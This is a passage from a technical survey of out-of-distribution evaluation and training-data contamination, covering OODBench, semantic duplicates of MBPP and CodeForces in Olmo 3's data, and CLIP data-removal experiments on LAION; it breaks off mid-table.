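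Long and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, much like the Oracle described earlier, to separate various test sets from ImageNet using a network's features. Comparing its results with the hand inspection shows that separability and new classes are different things:

| Test set | Images showing ImageNet classes | AUROC of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | None, by construction | 0.936 |
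| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.971 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.968 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | All, by construction | 0.964 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | All, by construction | 0.987 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | All, by construction | 0.665 |

Corrupted photographs of familiar classes were easier to separate from ImageNet than NINCO's new classes were. In SSB-hard, 41.6% of the images contain ImageNet classes. If the classifier had responded only to the absence of those classes, it could only have guessed on these images, and its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.79. It reached 0.968, so it must have used other differences between the datasets. The iNaturalist result also supports the caution of De la Jara and colleagues, whose similarity test barely distinguished that set from ImageNet.

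### OODBench and the inference from poor performance

Checking a test set for training classes requires knowing what those classes are. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are trained on huge collections of captions and conversations, and the developers of closed models don't publish their training data. *OODBench* tries to show that its items are OOD for such models anyway.

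Each item in *OODBench* pairs a photograph with an object in it and asks whether the image contains that object. The photographs come from public collections of everyday and street scenes. *OODBench* defines a pair as OOD if the object is marginal to the scene or has an unusual form. In practice, two image–text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, select the pairs. A model flags a pair if its matching score is below 0.05 or if another category scores higher. Pairs that both models flag form the hard subset. As printed, the second condition flags every object in a photograph except the best-matching one, so a handbag could be flagged just because its owner is also in the picture.

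The argument that these pairs are OOD has three steps, the first of which measures overlap with the training data. The researchers selected 50 open models whose public training sources included COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They applied their selection rule to COCO's training photographs and counted a pair as overlapping if any training text for that photograph mentioned the object. For 49 of the 50 models, the overlap was at most 5%, allowing for sampling error. With a limit of 2%, only 27 models passed.

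From the 49 passes, *OODBench* infers with 95% confidence that at least 89% of comparable models would pass. That calculation treats the 50 models as independent, but 13 of them are different sizes of InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, which probably share much of their training data. More importantly, the models had trained on these same photographs, but without text linking the photograph to the object. The same object could also appear with a label in thousands of other training images. The result therefore supports only a narrow claim about missing image–text pairs and doesn't show that the images or objects were new.

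The second step extends this result to the benchmark, which uses COCO's validation photographs. The researchers measured the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between flagged pairs from COCO's training and validation sets, using DINOv2 embeddings and comparing only pairs with the same category. In 95% of random splits of the training pairs, MMD² was at most 0.000447. Between training and validation pairs, its 95% confidence interval was 0.000184 to 0.000421, entirely below that value, so the researchers treat the two groups as equivalent. The models had seen the training photographs, so if the benchmark's photographs follow the same distribution, they are in-distribution in the most common sense of the term.

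The third step tests two older closed models, GPT-4o and a version of Gemini. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% on ordinary pairs to 65.1% on the hard subset, and Gemini's fell from 91.1% to 63.5%. None of 2,000 random shuffles of the labels produced a drop as large as the real ones. The drops were also similar to those of two open models, InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, within a tolerance based on the open models' variability. The paper concludes that the closed models treat the data as OOD too.

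The drops in accuracy are real, but the selection rule tends to pick hard items, and familiar items can be hard too. CLIP and BLIP-2 tend to give low scores to objects that are small, partly hidden or at the edge of the scene, and other models will also do worse on such objects. Difficult items would lower the accuracy of both open and closed models, so similar drops in the two groups don't show whether the items are novel or just difficult.

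*OODBench* describes hard samples as error-prone items that come from the training distribution, such as blurred or partly hidden objects. By that account, a hard item differs from an OOD one in its relation to the training data, but nobody outside the company can observe that relation for a closed model. Inferring it from the model's errors is circular, as described at the start.

The benchmark's results show that accuracy depends on more than the training data. Prompting Gemini to work step by step left its training data unchanged but raised its accuracy on the hard subset from 63.5% to 73.5%. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between the hard subset and ordinary pairs from 27.6 to 20.9 percentage points.

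A better test would use an open model and control for difficulty. Researchers could choose pairs that appear in the model's training text and match them to the flagged pairs by the object's size, position and visibility. If accuracy were equally low on both groups, difficulty would be enough to explain the drop. If accuracy were clearly lower on the flagged pairs, the missing text would be a plausible cause for that model. Neither result would show what GPT-4o or Gemini had trained on, so the evidence supports calling the items hard for those models, but not unseen.

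## Searching a language model's training data for equivalents of test items

Some developers publish their models' training data, so a researcher can search it for each test item. *OODBench* instead inferred the contents of GPT-4o's training data from the model's errors. But published data may contain a test problem in other words, in another programming language or as a special case of a broader problem. Searches that use little compute mostly miss these semantic duplicates, which match a test item in content but not in wording.

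### One programming problem and five kinds of search

MBPP is a set of short Python exercises that developers often use to test language models. Problem 125 is to find the maximum difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. The reference solution keeps a running total, adding 1 for each 0 and subtracting 1 for each 1. It resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative, and returns the largest value the total reached.

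Suppose a training set contains three related items:

- a near-copy, which differs only in saying "zeros" instead of "0s"
- a paraphrase: "Given a string of 0s and 1s, return the largest excess of zeros over ones in any contiguous block."
- a general version, which asks for the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the MBPP problem into this one.

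The near-copy and the paraphrase are invented for this example, but Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found the general version in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They report it in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*.

Searching for the whole problem statement as one string takes the least compute. A hit is strong evidence that the item was in the data, but one changed character causes a miss, so this search finds none of the three.

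An n-gram search instead counts how many sequences of n words from the test item appear in the data. A common length is 13 words, and the 25-word MBPP statement has 13 such sequences. All 13 contain the thirteenth word, "0s", so the near-copy matches none of them. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the 50-character string that starts at each word. It calls an item "clean" if fewer than 20% of its strings occur in the corpus, "dirty" if at least 80% do, and "suspicious" in between. Eight of the MBPP statement's 16 strings also occur in the near-copy, which would make the item suspicious.

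Approximate hashing estimates how much two whole documents overlap without comparing them directly. In MinHash, the usual method, a program splits each document into short word sequences, gives each sequence a pseudorandom number and keeps the smallest. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. The fraction of matches over many sets of random numbers is therefore a good estimate of the similarity. With three-word sequences, the near-copy has a similarity of 20/26, or 0.77, so a filter that removes documents above 0.8 would keep it. MinHash also misses an exact copy inside a long page. If the page has 1,000 sequences, 23 of which come from the problem, the similarity is only 0.023.

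| Search | Near-copy | Paraphrase | General version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole statement | No match | No match | No match |
| 13-word sequences | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| 50-character strings | 8 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Jaccard similarity, three-word sequences | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Embedding retrieval ranks training texts by how similar their embeddings are to the test item's, so it can find texts that share almost no wording with the item. It should rank the near-copy and the paraphrase highly, and Spiesberger and colleagues used it to find the general version. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) falls between string search and embedding retrieval. It searches trillion-word corpora for a phrase while allowing insertions, deletions and words of similar meaning, so it might match "zeros" to "0s" but would probably miss a complete rewording.

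Embedding retrieval also returns texts that share only a topic, such as other exercises on binary strings. The last and most expensive step is therefore to have a person or a language model judge each retrieved pair, which requires a definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues' judge accepted the general version because the MBPP problem is a special case of it. The match is not exact, because for a string of only 1s the MBPP solution returns 0 and the training solution returns −1. Accepting the pair still seems reasonable, since a model that has learnt one solution needs only a small change to produce the other.

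### Public search tools

Two public services make string search easy. Infini-gram sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase in trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) in a fraction of a second. Its *API Endpoint* documentation lists the full training data of several Olmo 2 models, at about 4.6 trillion tokens each, and collections such as RedPajama and the Pile. It does not list Olmo 3's data, but anyone can download that data and build an index. The second service, infini-gram mini, uses a compressed index. Its *API Endpoint* documentation lists about 83 terabytes of text, including seven web crawls from January to July 2025.

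These services can return a count of zero for text that is in the data they search. Infini-gram mini is case-sensitive, and infini-gram matches only whole tokens. When a query asks for two phrases near each other and one of them is very common, infini-gram examines only a random subset of the documents, so it may return zero even though the phrases occur together. A hit in a web crawl doesn't prove that a model was trained on the text, because developers filter crawls before training on them.

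*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the training data for text from a model's answer instead of the test item. It finds the longest passages of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and displays up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. The tool also works with Olmo 3, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement (2025). In one example, a model correctly solved a competition problem, and the tool found one line of its arithmetic in the training data. That match is not evidence that the problem itself was there, and the developers warn against assuming that a matching document caused the answer.

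OLMoTrace handles altered code badly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables breaks a program into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. The reference solution to problem 125 uses its running-total variable five times, so renaming that variable alone would fragment it.

Xu and colleagues used string search to check MBPP against four corpora and flagged between 0% and 1.4% of its problems as contaminated. Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning and got a very different result.

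### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates of four benchmarks: MBPP, CodeForces (competitive programming problems), MuSR (murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles). They took a 1% random sample of Olmo 3's two main pretraining collections, Dolma 3 and Dolmino. They also took all three datasets used to turn the base model into Olmo 3 Instruct, which contain about 2 million example conversations, 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. For the two programming benchmarks, the search had five steps:

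1. Embed every text with an encoder of 8 billion parameters. This took two days on eight H100 GPUs.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each benchmark problem and every training text, and keep the top 0.1% in each of the five datasets.
3. From these, take either the 100 closest texts or a random 100.
4. Have a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label each pair. A training text counts as a duplicate if it poses the same task as the test problem, poses a task that includes it, or supplies the insight needed to solve it.
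5. Have a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, check whether each flagged text really provides the algorithm that the test problem needs.

Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate among the 100 closest texts in each dataset. Similarity alone would not have been enough to identify the duplicates. Almost no pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but only 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8 were.

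To measure the judge's errors, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training task included the test task. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates in any category. They conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds.

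That conclusion is safe for MBPP, where about 90% of problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but less safe for CodeForces, where nearly all the candidates are non-duplicates. With 468 problems and 500 candidates each, the judge had up to 234,000 pairs to label, and the search confirmed 1,150 duplicates, or about 0.5%. If the judge mislabelled only 0.3% of non-duplicates as duplicates, 78% of problems would have at least one false match. The hand-labelled sample had only 23 CodeForces pairs per category, too few to rule out an error rate that low. The second judge presumably removes many of these errors, but checking the 1,150 confirmed pairs by hand would show how many remain.

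The figures also depend on counting problems that share an algorithm as duplicates. These are the main kinds that Spiesberger and colleagues found:

| Relation of the training text to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
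| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Programming contests arguably test whether someone can recognise a known algorithm in an unfamiliar problem. If so, most of the CodeForces matches are legitimate preparation. They still count against a claim that the model invented the method, so the researcher needs to say which claim the search is meant to check.

### What standard filters remove

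Developers usually try to remove test items from their training data before training. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had confirmed:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-word sequences | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
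| MinHash with 13-word sequences | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

This comparison is somewhat biased against the filters, because Ai2 had already filtered the data and may have removed the duplicates that are easiest to catch. It still shows that data can pass a standard filter and contain many equivalents of the test items.

Exact copies can also remain in training data. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set word for word. The ZebraLogic score that Ai2 reported for the model rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the increase largely to the copies. Ai2 has since corrected the error.

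### Why the search can prove presence but not absence

Finding no duplicates in a 1% random sample is weak evidence that the full corpus has none. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, the sample has a 5% chance of missing every duplicate of a problem when the corpus contains about 300 of them. If the judge also misses 30% of the duplicates in the sample, that count rises to about 430. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR problems, but the pretraining data could still contain hundreds for any one problem. Searching all of it at the same speed would take the eight GPUs roughly 200 days.

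The result also depends on how many candidates the judge checks for each problem. The judge found a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems when it checked only the closest match, and for about 76% when it checked the closest 100. Checking more candidates would probably find more duplicates. A report that a test set is free of duplicates therefore needs to state how much of the data the search covered, how many candidates it retrieved per item, and how often the judge misses a duplicate.

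### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

Finding a duplicate does not show that it raised the model's score. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. They used exact copies in some runs and new semantic duplicates in others. For MuSR, each semantic duplicate was a new story with the same underlying clues. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the fine-tuning data.

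Each benchmark had two controls. In one, the model trained on the corpus texts that were most similar to the benchmark items without being duplicates of them. The other was a related benchmark (TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP), on which scores should also rise if the model had learnt a general skill.

| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
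|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**: no fine-tuning | 66.0% overall | | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates (new story) | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| Similar non-duplicates | 68.6% overall | | 25.1% |
| **ZebraLogic**: no fine-tuning | 36.9% overall | | 50.1% |
| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Semantic duplicates (reworded) | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Similar non-duplicates | 22.9% overall | | – |
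| **MBPP**: no fine-tuning | 46.4% overall | | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar non-duplicates | 48.8% overall | | 53.1% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, even though the training data contained no duplicates of the unseen half. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that gains spread to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. A test item can therefore benefit from contamination even if a perfect search would find no duplicate of it.

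The other benchmarks gave different results. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one version that combined three kinds of rewriting lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. ZebraLogic is also a poor test of unseen items, since Olmo 3 had trained on about half of its items. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7.2 points, but the standard errors are about 3.4 points each, so the gain could be due to chance. The same duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval by nearly 12 points, so the MBPP gain was not shallow by Spiesberger and colleagues' definition.

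The related benchmarks are weak controls for the other two. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The similar non-duplicates are a more useful control because they show that topical similarity alone does not explain the gains. On MuSR, however, the gains could still come from training on examples in the benchmark's format rather than from duplication. The duplicates included many such examples with worked solutions, whereas the most similar texts in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and included no MuSR-like mysteries. Training on new mysteries from the same generator, with clues that match no test item, would show whether the gains require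 duplicates or only examples of the same type.

### The effect at an estimated natural rate

Half a benchmark is an unrealistically large dose, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a smaller one. About 40% of the randomly chosen MBPP candidates in the top 0.1% were duplicates, which suggests that 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given problem. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary training examples, then repeated this with 500 of the examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 problems was:

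| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each gain was statistically significant. The Olmo result is the least convincing because the duplicates had made no difference on these problems halfway through training. Part of the final gap arose because the accuracy of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Each mystery has two suspects, so 51% is about what guessing would give.

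Calling this rate natural is also debatable. It comes from MBPP, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. If each of MBPP's 257 test problems had duplicates at a rate of 4 in 10,000 training texts, up to 10% of all training texts would duplicate one of them, which seems high for a general corpus. The experiment is good evidence that a modest share of duplicates can raise scores on held-out items, but weaker evidence about how much duplicates inflate real benchmark scores.

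The effect of contamination on test scores may also depend on how the model is trained afterward. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that after contaminated pretraining, supervised fine-tuning raised scores only on the contaminated benchmark, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, also raised them on an uncontaminated one.

### When the training data are secret

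For most leading models, nobody outside the company can run these searches, so researchers use indirect evidence instead. The simplest method is to test the model on items written after its training data ends. The model cannot have trained on these items if their content is also new. But benchmark writers often take items from existing web pages, so researchers have to date the content as well as the benchmark. The cut-off must also cover the data used in later fine-tuning.

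Test items published after a model's training data was collected can soon appear in newer training data. Xu and colleagues found none of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, in a corpus that ends in 2022, but three of them were contaminated in a web crawl from January 2025. A late publication date also doesn't rule out semantic duplicates, since a new programming problem may need the same algorithm as hundreds of older ones.

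A model may score lower on a replacement benchmark because some of the tasks are faulty, rather than because it can no longer rely on memorised answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

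Researchers can also alter existing tasks and see whether scores fall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on modified versions and found drops of 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points. These drops suggest that the models had adapted to the original tasks, unless the changes also made the tasks harder. Testing human programmers, or models known not to have seen the originals, could show whether they did. If scores don't fall, the model may still have trained on semantic duplicates. In the MuSR experiment, a model fine-tuned on half the benchmark did equally well on the other half, so new problems of the same type would not have revealed the fine-tuning.

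The same paper reports more direct evidence from base models, some of which reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A model is unlikely to reproduce a long, distinctive text that it wasn't trained on. Failure to reproduce a text is only weak evidence that it was absent from the training data, since models don't memorize most of what they are trained on.

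Membership-inference tests try to detect whether a model was trained on a text, usually from how well the model predicts it. One of the simplest compares the model's prediction error with the text's compressed size, so that repetitive text isn't mistaken for training data merely because it is easy to predict. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 18 such tests on Olmo 2 models, whose training data are public. They matched training texts with unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best tests had an average AUROC of only 0.68.

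The matching matters because many earlier evaluations compared old training texts with newer unseen ones. A test could then succeed by picking up when a text was written rather than whether the model had trained on it. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUROCs changed by up to 0.42. Anyone applying such a test to a benchmark therefore needs unseen texts of the same kind and age for comparison.

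Stronger tests exist, but they need resources that outsiders rarely have. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that LiRA, which trains reference models for comparison, could easily beat guessing on pretrained language models. Training those models is expensive and requires suitable data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that none of the methods it tried could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on, and that the signals were less stable for commercial models. Even a perfect membership test would detect only the exact text, so it could miss a semantic duplicate.

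Developers' own reports are the only substitute based on the training data itself. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the reports for nine model releases and found that all the methods named in them compared wording. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a semantic filter, and it did not describe the filter.

A newer NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes a search by meaning. NVIDIA used n-grams and embeddings to find possible matches between its post-training data and 30 benchmarks, then had a language model judge them. The company removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the data, which matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. To test the judge, NVIDIA mixed more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations, with a similar number of unrelated texts. The judge detected 87.5% of the altered versions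 for one benchmark and 79.1% for the other, with only one false alarm.

This is much better evidence than a statement that the developer ran an n-gram filter, because outsiders can see what the search would have missed. But the search covers only post-training data, and the company removed only the matches its judge considered severe. The judge's error rates come from deliberately altered questions, so they may not apply to different problems with the same algorithm, which are the most common kind of duplicate in Olmo 3's data.

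## Removing similar training data and retraining

A removal experiment tests whether a model needed the training data that closely matches a test input, which finding the match alone does not show. Researchers remove the suspected data from the training set, train a new model on the rest, and check whether its performance falls.

Measuring how similar test images are to training images does not show whether the similarity causes a model's accuracy. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) compared each image in ImageNet-Sketch with its closest match in LAION-400M, the larger collection from which LAION-200M comes. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified about 35% of sketches correctly when the closest match had a cosine similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the similarity was close to 1. The similar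 training images may have caused the higher accuracy. But simple, typical sketches may also be both common on the web and easy to recognise, in which case accuracy would stay high even if the matches were removed from the training data.

### The design of a removal experiment

A removal experiment has six steps:

1. Write a rule for what to remove, before seeing any results. The rule might cover every image above a certain similarity to a test image, every image in a certain style, or every sentence that mentions a certain person.
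2. Remove everything that fits the rule.
3. Make a control set by removing the same amount of data at random from the items that do not fit the rule.
4. Train new models from scratch on the full, filtered and control sets, with the same settings and several random seeds.
5. Compare the models on the test in question and on other tests that the removal should not affect.
6. Check what remains, by inspecting a random sample of the filtered data and by searching it with a different method from the one used to filter it.

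The control is necessary because a model may get worse just from having less training data. Truncation avoids this problem by drawing replacements for the removed data, but real collections rarely contain any. The other tests show whether the removal damaged the model in general.

If accuracy falls much further than in the control, the removed data contributed to it. If accuracy does not fall, the remaining data were enough to produce the behaviour, but they may still include plenty of material like the test inputs. The last step therefore matters most when the removal seems to have no effect. Two studies of CLIP show how much this step can affect the conclusion.

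### Removing the images closest to each test image

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed near-duplicates from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images (LAION-200M) and barely changed CLIP's accuracy. They then removed 50, 100 or 150 million of these images, choosing either those most similar to a test set, those least similar to it, or a random selection. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell much faster when they removed the most similar images than when they removed random ones. CLIP trained on only the 100 million images most similar to the sketches reached 50.2%, compared with 48.6% when trained on all 200 million.

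The researchers checked whether the most similar images were simply the best ones in LAION by testing the same models on handwritten digits and house numbers, which look nothing like the images used to guide the removal. In several cases, removing the most similar images improved accuracy on these tests, so those images were not better for every purpose.

But removing 50 million images takes out much more than close matches. The test set's original reference is ImageNet, so the researchers wanted to remove only the images that made LAION closer to the test set than ImageNet is. For each test image, they found the highest similarity to any ImageNet training image. They call the set of these values the similarity gap, although a higher value means a closer match.

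Suppose the test set consists of three sketches, of a dog, a teapot and a violin, whose closest ImageNet images have similarities of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.50. The similarity gap is then these three numbers, and each serves as a limit for its own sketch. The rule removes a LAION image if it exceeds any of the limits:

| LAION image | Similarity to dog (limit 0.60) | Similarity to teapot (limit 0.75) | Similarity to violin (limit 0.50) | Result |
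|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a similar dog | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Removed |
| Drawing of a cello | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.55 | Removed |
| Cartoon teapot | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.30 | Kept |
| Sketch of a horse | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.29 | Kept |

The cartoon teapot stays even though its similarity of 0.72 is well above the cello's 0.55, because ImageNet already contains a closer match for the teapot sketch. The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to LAION, so after the removal, the closest training image to each test sketch was exactly as close as the closest one in ImageNet.

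About 97% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet. Even so, removing all the LAION images that exceeded a limit took out only 8.3 million, or about 4% of the training set. The researchers repeated the procedure for other test sets, including the renditions in ImageNet-R, and retrained CLIP each time:

| Images removed from training | Number removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | Ordinary ImageNet test images |
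|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.21% | 72.90% | 68.66% |
| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.78% | 69.35% | 68.34% |
| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.92% | 69.48% | 68.71% |
| Too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.12% | 67.88% | 68.05% |

The drop from 50.21% to 44.78% is small compared with the advantage over ImageNet-trained models that it was meant to explain. According to the trend among those models, one with 68.34% accuracy on ordinary images would reach only about 14% on the sketches. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-101, which had a higher accuracy of 77.2% on ordinary images, reached 27.6% on the sketches.

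This part of the study had no control run that removed the same number of images at random. But four other runs that each removed fewer than 400,000 images changed accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by at most 0.63 percentage points, so the drop of 5.4 points is probably not noise. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, which suggests that the removal did not damage the model in general.

The researchers concluded that high similarity between training and test images could not explain CLIP's performance, and that CLIP used the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features. They added that they had not measured true OOD performance, because sketches of other animals and objects, like the horse in the example, remained in the training data. Measuring it would require removing every sketch, and they doubted that anyone could define the category well enough. For example, it was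 unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph counted as a sketch.

Even with the closest images matched, the pruned LAION set still had many more fairly close images than ImageNet. The researchers counted training images whose similarity to a test sketch was more than 90% of that sketch's limit, and found 8.9 million in the pruned LAION set and 131,000 in ImageNet.

### Removing the whole domain

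The 2023 study corrected for sample contamination (near-copies of test images) but not for domain contamination (other images in the same style). In a 2024 follow-up with several of the same authors, Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched the set from which they had removed 12.4 million images. At least 6.4% of it, or about 12 million images, still consisted of renditions. The same search found about 16 million renditions in LAION-200M, so the removal had left about three-quarters of those the search could identify.

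To remove the rest, they needed a domain classifier, a model that sorts images by style. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the image preserved fine texture. Images that mixed natural and rendition elements, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, were ambiguous. Two more people relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label on 93% of them.

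The researchers trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and used 3,000 others to set the thresholds. They chose a precision of 98%, meaning that 98% of the images a classifier accepted as natural were natural. Such high precision lowered recall, the share of all natural images that a classifier accepts, to only 41% for the best natural-image classifier. Applied to LAION, that classifier selected about 57 million images, which became LAION-Natural.

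Keeping only images confidently classified as photographs is much safer than removing only those confidently classified as renditions. At the same precision, the best classifier for renditions found 35% of them in the images used to set the threshold and 41% in a separate test. Removing only what it found would have left about 60% of the renditions in the data. Because the classifier missed so many, the counts above are minimums. The researchers labelled 26% of the 19,000 random images as renditions by hand, while the classifier at its strict setting flagged only 7.9% of LAION.

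They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, several of which mixed styles. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, for example, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. The strict setting reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to about 16,000 and ImageNet-Sketch from about 51,000 to 35,000.

The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on a random sample of LAION of the same size. They also trained it on two mixed sets, in which renditions replaced some of the photographs. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests:

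| Training set (about 57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions swapped in | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.58% | 42.07% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. It was slightly more accurate on natural images, so the filter had not simply made the training set worse. The relative drop in accuracy on renditions was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images.

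The mixed sets provide much stronger evidence. Putting renditions back raised accuracy from 17.81% to over 40% without increasing the amount of data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP's strong performance on renditions came largely from training on renditions, which reversed the main conclusion of the 2023 study.

### Why both results can be right

The first experiment showed that CLIP mostly does not need training images that are closer to each test sketch than anything in ImageNet, while the second showed that it largely does need images in the style of the test set. In the example with three test sketches, a model retrained without the drawing of the dog can still learn from the sketch of the horse how lines on white paper represent fur, legs and ears.

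The 2023 measurements therefore remain valid, but the follow-up overturned the inference drawn from them, that CLIP's accuracy on sketches showed an ability to generalise to unfamiliar styles. That inference required the remaining training data to contain few sketches, but it contained millions.

The accuracies of 44.78% and 17.81% are not directly comparable. The first model trained on more than three times as many images as the second, and its accuracy is for ImageNet-Sketch alone. The second model's accuracy is an average over seven test sets, including some very crude drawings. It is still well above guessing, so training on photographs seems to help a model recognize renditions to some extent.

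### Classifier errors, ambiguous images and lost diversity

Some of that remaining accuracy may come from renditions that the filter missed. On the separate test images, the classifier's precision was 95% instead of 98%. An error rate of 2% to 5% would mean that 1.1 to 2.8 million images in LAION-Natural were not clearly natural, though many of these may be ambiguous rather than outright sketches. Such errors would make the effect of removing renditions look smaller than it is, so they don't weaken the conclusion.

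Ambiguous images are a more serious complication because LAION-Natural excludes them too. At the strict setting, the classifiers left 64% of LAION as ambiguous, so the random sample differed from LAION-Natural in much more than its renditions. The mixed sets largely resolve this problem. They contained only images classified as natural or as renditions, yet models trained on them were at least as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample.

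The researchers also did not control which objects appeared in each set. If the renditions had helped mainly by adding objects missing from LAION-Natural, accuracy on natural images should also have risen, but it fell slightly.

Removing a whole domain also makes the training data less diverse, which can hurt performance on that domain for a different reason. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the two effects. They trained small CLIP models on photographs combined with other kinds of image, while keeping the size of the training set comparable and controlling the mix of object classes. Accuracy on sketches was:

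| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
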